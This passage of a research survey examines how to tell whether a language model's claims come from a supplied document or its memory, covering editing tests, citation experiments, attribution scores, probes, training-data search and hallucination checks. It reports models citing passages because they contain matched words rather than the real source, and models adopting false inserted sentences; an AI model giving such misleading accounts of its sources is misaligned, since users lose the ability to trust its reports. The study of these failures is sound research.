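Editing the passage only partly shows whether the model took 1037 from the original, because the edited run shows what the model does when the passage says 1866. The model could have recalled 1037 from memory in the original run and still copy 1866 from the edited passage. It could also have copied 1037 from the original passage but answer 1037 from memory when the passage says 1866.

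A model may have relied on the original passage but reject the edited one because it is implausible. An empire founded by an eleventh-century ruler can't have begun in 1866. If such rejections are common, the measured rate should rise as the false date moves further from the true one, and it did:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
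| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring provenance, so 4.6% and 8.5% are the better estimates for these two models.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have answered from memory at first and then followed the document once it was edited. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of these. Those 191 claims are grounded by the definition used here, since they change when the document does, but the model might have written the original numbers without the document.

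Newer models follow documents even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rates were still at least 97% for the third of the questions about the most popular subjects, so ignorance doesn't explain the false answers.

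On a sample of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata then warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. They followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had instead given their own answers earlier in the conversation, they followed the document about 85% of the time, and less often for popular subjects than for obscure ones.

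An editing test would therefore label nearly all of these answers "document" under one instruction and most of them "memory" under another. Both results can be accurate for their prompts, but they mainly show how a model handles a conflict between the document and its memory. They may be weak evidence of where its answer came from when there was no conflict.

How researchers write the false document also affects the results. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time when researchers swapped names inside existing passages. In the other, models followed newly written passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a swapped name is easier to detect because the rest of the passage still fits the original name. Abbas and colleagues also swap values inside existing passages, so the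 models they test may sometimes detect the mismatch.

### Moving the citation

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations, rather than the answers, of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so if the model now cites this passage, it is probably matching words.

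When the altered passage came from a random document, 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase cited that passage. The share was 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and four-word phrases. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

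They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the same passage without the added words:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words added) − P(cites passage | words not added)

For a passage that the model had not cited, the second term is zero, because removing the added words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. For a passage that it had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the result depends on which citations count. If any citation of the passage counts, the attributable rate is negative, because the model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them. The first figure alone would suggest widespread post-rationalization. If only citations for the claim in question count, the attributable rate is between 11% and 20%.

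Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for passages in the prompt that the model had not cited for the claim in question. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
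| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training produced no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the original model. Khan and Bhuyan could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible. The rewards also make this result unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage loses no reward.

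To give every model the same evidence, however, the researchers switched off the agents' searching and supplied five fixed passages. Search-R1 then declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would otherwise have searched again. An agent that chooses its own passages might cite them differently.

The control subtracts nothing here, so it doesn't explain why these rates are so far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. Part of the gap arises because they counted only answers that repeated the phrase. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and phrases.

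A citation that moves shows that the choice of citation depended on the added words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that a model that cites the altered passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, because the added words are in it. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this applies.

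### How a model decides to cite

If a model can change its citation without changing its answer, the two may come from partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this separation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model short factual questions, each with either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. For example, the relevant document might say "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can either open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

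The researchers copied internal states from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, and the other way round. They measured how far each copy shifted the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop. One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the state at this word could restore the citation or remove it. The state seems to encode whether the name appeared earlier in the document.

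Many attention heads and MLPs in the middle layers then affect whether the model cites, and disrupting a single head could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend on matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with answering.

They also changed the strength of the parts they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. A model's citations can therefore change somewhat independently of its answers.

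The evidence for name matching is limited because the irrelevant documents were sentences of the same form about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell them from relevant ones. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, much like the passage about Berlin's nightlife. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Their detailed analysis covers one model reading one short document at a time.

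### Removing passages

Researchers can also estimate how much each passage contributed to an answer by leaving passages out. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this many times with random selections. It keeps the model's original answer fixed and measures how probable that answer is with each selection. With two passages, it then fits

log P(answer) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

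where m₁ is 1 if the first passage is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and m₂ does the same for the second. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the passages' scores. The fit includes a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero, so that only passages with a clear effect get a score.

Suppose the prompt for the museum question contains the attendance sheet and a leaflet that calls Oslo the capital of Norway. With invented numbers, the log-probabilities of two parts of the answer might be:

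| Passages in the prompt | "4,318" | "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8.0 | −0.2 |
| Sheet only | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Leaflet only | −8.0 | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.1 |

For "4,318", the sheet gets a weight of 7.5 and the leaflet gets 0. The sheet is the model's only source for the figure, so the method works well. For "Oslo", the leaflet gets a weight of only 0.1, and the penalty may reduce that to zero. The leaflet contains the fact, and the model may have taken it from there, but it can also produce the answer from memory when the leaflet is removed. A low weight can therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model could produce the same fact from memory.

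Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on claims they had labelled with the editing test. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models.

A different comparison worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. The researchers measured how the model's prediction of the disputed number changed when they removed all the passages. But this mostly detects whether the model already knew the number. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, 13.2% came from memory according to the editing test, compared with 2.9% of the others. When the researchers looked only at claims the model already knew, the AUROC fell to 0.65. A model that already knows a number is more likely to answer from memory, but it may still have taken the number from the passages.

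### When the model has already learned the passage

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what three open models knew by further training them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, so it had learned from the texts. Each test question then came with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts held out of this training.

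They tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods. Because these methods produce scores instead of source labels, the researchers devised rules for converting them. For ContextCite, they divided each passage's score by the highest score, giving s, and compared it with

memory score = p × (1 − s)

where p measures how well the model can produce the answer without any passages. If p is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the memory score is 0.56. This is higher than 0.3, so the passage gets the label "memory".

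All four methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best, TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, scored 52%.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the labels record whether a passage was in the training texts, not which source the model used to answer. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages, so removing a held-out passage might not change the answer. In that case, a method that measured every passage's effect perfectly would label the passage "memory", and the test would count that label as a mistake.

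In a more informative measurement, they compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after the additional training. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and the top-ranked passages carry most of the weight. The passages hadn't changed, so the scores depend heavily on the model as well as on the text. Together with the tests by Abbas and colleagues, whose labels come from the model's behaviour, this is good evidence that scores based on removing passages are a poor guide to where a claim came from.

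### A probe trained on one source at a time

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* avoids conflicts by making only one source available in each training example. Its researchers took passages from Wikipedia and picked out names. For example, a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265 mentions King Henry III. They first used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could produce the name without the passage:

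- If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory.
- If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to take it from the passage.

They then had the model complete a final sentence that called for the name, and trained a linear probe to predict the source from the model's hidden states. The probe combines all the layers, using a learned weight for each. This method produced about 24,000 to 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

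The score was F1 averaged over the two classes, with a maximum of 1. At the last token of the name, the probe scored 0.94 to 0.96. At the first token of the answer, before the model had written the whole name, it scored 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers that read only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording explains some of the probe's performance but not most of it.

The researchers then applied the probe to other kinds of question without retraining it:

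| Test | Source of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A passage contains a fact the model doesn't know | document | 92% to over 99% correct |
| No passage | memory | 96% to over 99% correct |
| A known fact with an unrelated passage | memory | 92% labelled "memory" |
| A known fact with an unrelated passage that contains the same words | memory | 72% correct |
| The passage contradicts memory | shown by the model's answer | F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |
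| The passage and memory agree | unknown | 87% labelled "document" |

The training method allows two shortcuts. One is to detect whether the name has already appeared, because it is always in the passage in the "document" examples and never in the "memory" examples. The probe's score dropped to 72% when an unrelated passage contained the same words, which suggests that it partly relies on this shortcut. A more complex probe relied on it much more and scored only 54% on the same test.

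The probe could also be using familiarity as a shortcut, because the model learned all the names in the "memory" examples in training and none of those in the "document" examples. But in the last row of the table, the probe usually chose "document" for facts the model had learned in training, which is evidence against this explanation.

That row is the hardest to interpret. The researchers conclude that models usually rely on the passage when either the passage or memory would suffice. But the name appeared in the passage, so the probe might have output "document" for that reason alone. No independent label shows which explanation is right.

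The probe also transferred unevenly across subjects. Its F1 was between 0.37 and 0.63 on questions about companies and their products, which were almost absent from the training examples.

### How the two results fit together

The probe's high scores are compatible with the attribution methods' near-chance scores because the tests measured different things. The probe learned to separate answers that could have come from only one source, using labels for where the model could have found a particular name. Trinh and colleagues asked about passages in a setting where memory was always enough to answer the question, and their labels describe a passage's history.

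The methods also use different evidence. Most of the attribution methods measure changes in the answer's probability, but removing a passage may not change it if the model can answer from memory. The probe uses hidden states, which can differ even when the answer is equally probable.

In the museum example, ContextCite might give the leaflet almost no weight for "Oslo" while the probe labels the name "document". Both could be right if the model took "Oslo" from the leaflet but would have produced the same name from memory without it.

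Researchers still disagree about whether a claim's source can be identified when both the document and the model's memory support it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* presents hidden states as revealing the source even when the two don't conflict. Trinh and colleagues say that existing approaches, including this probe, fail when the model has already learned what is in the document, but they didn't test the probe. Abbas and colleagues found no usable sign of the source in a model's output probabilities while the passages were in the prompt. They didn't test any method that reads hidden states, which could still hold information that the probabilities lack.

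When the document and the model's memory agree, editing the document can't settle which one a claim came from, because the edit creates a different case, in which they conflict.

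## Can a passage be traced to memorized training text?

Researchers can often find a passage in a model's training text, but a match doesn't prove that the model got the passage from there. Searching requires access to the training data, which the Allen Institute for AI has published for its OLMo models. The tests described so far can at best label a claim "memory". To trace such a claim to its source, researchers look up its exact words in the training text, count how often those words occur together, or estimate how much each training document affected the answer.

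### Kinds of memorization

A model can reuse its training text in several ways:

| Kind | What the model reuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | A long passage, word for word | The lyrics of a song |
| Filled-in template | A familiar form with new details | Halvorsen and Lund, "Pricing the Small Museum", 2017 |
| Habit of continuation | A word that often comes next | "5" after "appearing" |

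Memorized text can be grounded. A model that recites a poem on request is recalling that particular poem, so the words are grounded in its parametric memory. But if the model adds a stock sentence about free admission because such sentences often follow attendance figures, that sentence is pattern-matched.

Verbatim copying is the easiest kind of memorization to measure. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes the most common test, in which a researcher gives the model the first tokens of a text and checks whether its continuation matches a passage in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports such a test on several models with public training data. OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training document exactly in 1.3% of its continuations, and Comma, another open model, did so in 2.2%.

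Comma was much more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data. It reproduced 0.9% of passages that appeared once, 1.1% of those that appeared two to nine times, and 48.5% of those that appeared ten or more times. The last rate is a rough estimate because only 26 of the 1,000 passages were in that group, but those passages accounted for more than half of the copying.

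Models also memorize some text that appears only rarely in their training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) calls this *recollection* and uses *recitation* for copying very frequent text. Finding only one copy of a passage therefore doesn't rule out memorization.

### Searching for exact matches

*Infini-gram* is a search engine that can find and count any phrase in trillions of tokens. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so it can find them without reading the whole text.

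Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on top of infini-gram that traces OLMo's answers. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made any longer. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
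4. Merge stretches that overlap, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the whole answer.

The first step needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer. Suppose the answer contains "Oslo, the capital of Norway since". If the training text never contains this phrase, it might fall between "Oslo, the capital of Norway has" and "Oslo, the capital of Norway was" in the sorted list. One of these two neighbours must contain the longest match, which here is "Oslo, the capital of Norway".

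For the second step, the software multiplies together how common each token is:

score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

A stretch's score is the product of its tokens' shares of all the training text, and the stretches with the lowest scores are kept. Six common tokens that each make up 5% of the text score 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Four rarer tokens that each make up 0.1% score 10⁻¹², so the shorter stretch is more distinctive.

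In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, which gives about 23 stretches and at most 230 snippets. Searching 3.2 billion documents took 4.5 seconds on average. The documents include the text from OLMo's initial training and the instructions and examples from its later training.

Liu and colleagues show what the tool returned for three of OLMo's answers. The first included the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found web pages with the same wording. The second was a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The third was a correct solution to a problem from the AIME mathematics contest. The line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in OLMo's later training data.

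### Why a match doesn't prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. For example, the model may have copied the line about 210, or it may have calculated 10! / (4! × 6!) and produced the same text. A search returns the same document in both cases.

A common phrase such as "Oslo, the capital of Norway" probably appears in thousands of training documents, and the tool would show ten of them at random. The model's knowledge of this fact may depend on all the matching documents together, or on others that state it in different words.

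A missing match is also hard to interpret. A search would find no copy of the reference to Halvorsen and Lund, since the work doesn't exist. That would be a reason for suspicion, but a search can also miss a real reference if the model writes it in a different citation style than the training text uses.

Templates with new details are especially hard to trace by exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this on code in which the researchers renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, because snippets that short rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many other documents share.

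### Scoring the habit of continuation

An exact match for a phrase of two or three words is weak evidence of memorization, because almost any such phrase appears somewhere in trillions of training tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, therefore compare the model's preferences with frequencies in the training text. Their method, *STIM*, scores each token, while the direction of Hong and colleagues gives a whole question one score for reasoning or memory.

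For each token in a reasoning step, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely at that point. It then looks up how often each candidate occurs in the same context in the training text, and calculates

score = ρ(probabilities of the 20 candidates, frequencies of the 20 candidates)

where ρ is the *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. STIM does this for three contexts:

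- The *local* score uses the words immediately before the token. It takes the longest run of them that appears in the training text followed by the token the model chose, and counts how often each candidate follows that run.
- The *mid-range* score uses the model's own answer so far. STIM finds the shortest opening part of the answer that makes the model write the token even without the question. It picks the five most influential tokens in that part and counts how often each candidate appears near them.
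- The *long-range* score does the same with the five most influential tokens of the question.

The highest score shows which context best matches the model's preferences. Li and colleagues call it the dominant source.

In a simplified example with five candidates instead of 20, suppose a model has written "'pitanga' appearing" and is about to give a number. (A pitanga is a fruit.) The rankings might be:

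| Candidate | Rank by the model's probability | Rank by frequency after "appearing" | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n candidates and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, was asked to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list of pitangas and yumberries. It went through the list one element at a time, then described "pitanga" as "appearing 5 times at positions 1, 2, 5, 7, and 10". The "5" scored 0.81 for local memorization, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. Li and colleagues conclude that a frequent phrase influenced the model more than the actual count did.

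The "5" may instead be the result of a real but faulty count, and its high local score may be a coincidence. The list in the paper has nine elements, six of them pitangas, but the model's answer includes a tenth position, so the paper has probably left one element out. If the missing element was another yumberry near the start, the pitangas were at positions 1, 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The model's five positions would then all be correct, and its only mistake would be missing the one at position 9.

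STIM measures a correlation, so it can't show which of these explanations is right. Training makes a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training text, so some correlation is likely even for tokens that the model works out. To show that the phrase caused the error, a researcher would have to change the wording before the number and see whether the count changes.

### How well the scores find errors

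Li and colleagues tested STIM on four tasks, each in a familiar and a rare version. For example, the rare school maths problems used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, which lowered OLMo 2's accuracy from 82% to 26%. The researchers took 200 wrong answers from each version of each task. They used one model to find the first faulty step and another, GPT-4o, to mark the wrong tokens in it.

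| Task | Local source dominant in wrong tokens (familiar version) | Local source dominant in wrong tokens (rare version) | Top-scored token is wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 67% | 47% | 45.5% | 15.8% |
| Formulas | 52% | 44% | 41.0% | 20.9% |
| Counting | 52% | 66% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| Capitalizing titles | 65% | 65% | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| All tasks | | | 31.2% | 14.2% |

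The local source was the most common one in every case, and dominated in up to 67% of wrong tokens. But these shares cover only wrong tokens, and if the local source dominates just as often in correct tokens, it has no special connection with errors.

The last two columns are better evidence because they compare tokens within the same step. The highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. STIM is still a weak detector, because even in a step already known to be faulty, it picks a sound token more than two-thirds of the time. Chance is also a low standard, since it means picking any word in the step, including words such as "wolves", when most errors in arithmetic are in the numbers. Picking a number at random might do nearly as well as STIM on some tasks.

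### Familiar and rare problems

A high score means different things on familiar and rare problems. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on familiar problems, but lower scores on rare problems.

For example, "21" usually follows "10 + 11 =" in ordinary text. A model that repeats this pattern is right if the problem uses decimal numbers but wrong if it uses binary, where the answer is 101. The score is high in both cases. A frequent continuation is usually correct when a problem resembles the training text, but often wrong when it doesn't.

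The difference is too small to be useful on its own. In a repeat of the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average scores on familiar problems were 0.392 for correct steps and 0.356 for wrong ones. On rare problems, they were 0.443 for correct steps and 0.468 for wrong ones. A user who saw a score of 0.45 would learn almost nothing about whether the step was right.

### Did the researchers search the right text?

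STIM's frequencies should come from the model's training text. Li and colleagues say they searched Dolma 1.7, which they describe as OLMo 2's training corpus, but that description is mostly wrong.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists the data OLMo 2 was trained on. Of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the main training mix, 3.71 trillion came from DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages. Only five smaller parts, together less than 3% of the mix, came from Dolma 1.7: academic papers, scientific preprints, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, and encyclopaedia text. A separate breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) attributes the same five parts to Dolma 1.7.

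Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* now lists one index for Dolma 1.7 and another for the full training data of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that Li and colleagues used. They may have searched the OLMo 2 index and misnamed it, but if they searched Dolma 1.7, as they report, most of their counts come from text that OLMo 2 was not trained on in that form.

This probably matters little for a phrase like "appearing 5", which should be about equally common in any large collection of English text. It matters more for arithmetic, because after the main stage OLMo 2 trained on billions of tokens of artificial math problems and on the training questions of GSM8K, the source of Li and colleagues' word problems. This text is the most likely to have taught the model set phrases for such problems, and Dolma 1.7 would be a poor guide to how often those phrases appeared in OLMo 2's training data.

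Counts of words that appear near each other can also be inaccurate. By default, infini-gram looks for words within 100 tokens of each other, and it estimates the count from a sample when a word has more than 50,000 matches. According to its documentation, a simple search such as "birds AND oil" can return zero as a result. STIM's mid-range and long-range scores rely on such counts, often for very common tokens such as digits and multiplication signs.

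### Estimating the effect of a training document

*Influence functions* address cause more directly by estimating how an output would change if the model had trained without a particular document. Removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the outputs would give an exact answer, but this would require a new training run for every document. Even a limited check takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its influence scores by retraining.

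The estimate uses *gradients*. A gradient lists how much the loss on a piece of text would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The influence of a document on an answer is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

where the two g's are gradients and H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also made the answer more likely. Dividing by the curvature allows for the fact that some weights move more easily than others.

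Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 2 and 1. If the answer's gradient is (3, 1) and the document's is (2, −1), the influence is 3 × 2 / 2 + 1 × (−1) / 1 = 2. The document helped the answer through the first weight and slightly hurt it through the second.

Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss can't fall any further, which is rarely true of language models.

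### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare reasoning with recall. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions included calculating (7 − 4) × 7 and finding the slope of a line between two points. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answer.

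| What the researchers found among the most influential documents | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question, in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a mathematical question, in the top 500 | 7.4% of questions | none |
| A method for calculating a slope, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 questions | 20 of 20 questions |

The influential documents often stated the answer to a factual question, while for slope questions they often showed how to find the answer, in a formula or in code. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

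Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from many documents to answer mathematical questions, rather than retrieving the answers. One objection is that the 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training data, and the answers may have been elsewhere in it. The researchers partly rule this out. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents with the result of a step, but none of these documents ranked in the top 500.

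The finding is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't settle the dispute about "approximate retrieval". Kambhampati thinks models combine familiar steps from many examples, in which case documents with similar steps would also be influential. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that first trained on abstract procedures then learned language, code and informal mathematics faster and better. Procedures can therefore carry over to new material, though the experiment doesn't show how a model produced any particular answer.

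### Do influence scores find the right documents?

A method that traces answers to training text by comparing gradients could pick out a document because it looks like the answer, rather than because it taught the model the content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same questions into different answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients. Different sets of questions with the same type of format had an adjusted similarity of about 0.4, while the same questions with different types of format had a similarity of about 0.

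Kim and colleagues studied examples from later training and did not correct for curvature, so their result doesn't apply directly to Ruis and colleagues' rankings. Ruis and colleagues had also tested for this problem with questions that looked like their mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. They still found that the layout of the reasoning steps explained some of the overlap between mathematical questions.

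In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores against the results of retraining. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that supported certain facts. For "Paris is the capital of France", for example, they removed sentences that mention both Paris and France. If only the first model gave a fact correctly, its answer must have depended on the removed sentences, and a good influence score should rank those sentences highly.

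At best, 35% of the ten training sentences scored as most influential for a fact mentioned both of the names in it. In models trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. With one of the three methods tested, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names, and some of these were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These sentences may still have had an effect. A model trained on many sentences about Paris may be more likely to name Paris in any answer, without having learned the fact in question. In another result that fits this explanation, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 test facts right. Without the supporting sentences, it got 261 of those wrong but still got about 400 right. The researchers may have missed some sentences that used other names for the same things, but the model probably also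 inferred or guessed many answers. A model can therefore get a fact right without having learned it from a sentence that states it.

Later work has made influence functions more practical to use repeatedly. Researchers can store each document's gradient and reuse it for every new question, but one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Storing gradients for the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked would take 80 million gigabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, mainly by keeping only the most informative directions and storing a single bit for each. The compressed gradients for the same documents would fit into 80 gigabytes.

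Heo and colleagues tested their method on fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It did about as well as other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. But on these models they compared the compressed scores only with uncompressed ones, which may also be wrong. They compared scores with the results of retraining only on the much smaller GPT-2. They also did not repeat Ruis and colleagues' comparison of facts and procedures, so it is unclear whether that finding holds for larger models.

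### Secret data, other wordings and common facts

Outsiders can't search the training data of most widely used models because the developers keep it secret. Ruis and colleagues could rank Cohere's training documents because several of them worked at the company. A developer could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the results, but users would have to trust that the search was complete.

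Even with full access, a search for exact words misses documents that express the same thing differently. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer to an English factual question in an influential document written in Spanish or Portuguese. OLMoTrace would not match such a document to the answer, even though the document may have taught the model the fact. Influence functions can find it because they compare effects on the model's weights instead of words.

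Frequent text is harder to interpret when it is also true. "Norway" and "Oslo" occur together very often, so "Oslo" would have many exact matches and probably a high STIM score, whether the model recalled Norway's capital or simply wrote the city that most often appears near the country's name. Telling these apart requires changing the question. A model that also answers "Oslo" when asked for Norway's second-largest city, which is Bergen, is probably following the association.

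## Do repeated answers, altered questions and self-explanations separate them?

Each of these checks catches some pattern-matched claims and misses others. Repeating a question exposes details that the model makes up differently each time, but not an error that it repeats. Altering questions shows how well a skill carries over to unfamiliar cases, but reveals little about how the model produced a particular sentence. A model's explanation of where its answer came from can depend on how it produced the answer, though researchers have shown this only in a simple setting. Most of these methods require only asking the model more questions, so people can use them on models whose weights and training data are secret.

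### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this variation to look for made-up statements. When a model is asked again, its answers should agree on a fact it has learned but will probably differ on a detail it made up.

The method generates N new answers and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the sentence. The judgement x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for anything else, and the sentence's score is the average:

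score = (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(N)) / N

Suppose that 17 of 20 new answers to the museum question don't support the sentence citing Halvorsen and Lund, two support it, and one is unclear. The score is 17.5/20, or about 0.88, which suggests that the model made up the reference.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, most of them about people. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing would score 73 and a perfect detector 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Wholly invented sentences were much harder to find in passages that were not invented throughout. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on that task, where guessing would score 29.7.

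A sentence can also mix true and false details, and a single score doesn't show which is which. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore applies the same kind of check to individual facts.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The simplest version then counts the answers in each group and calculates

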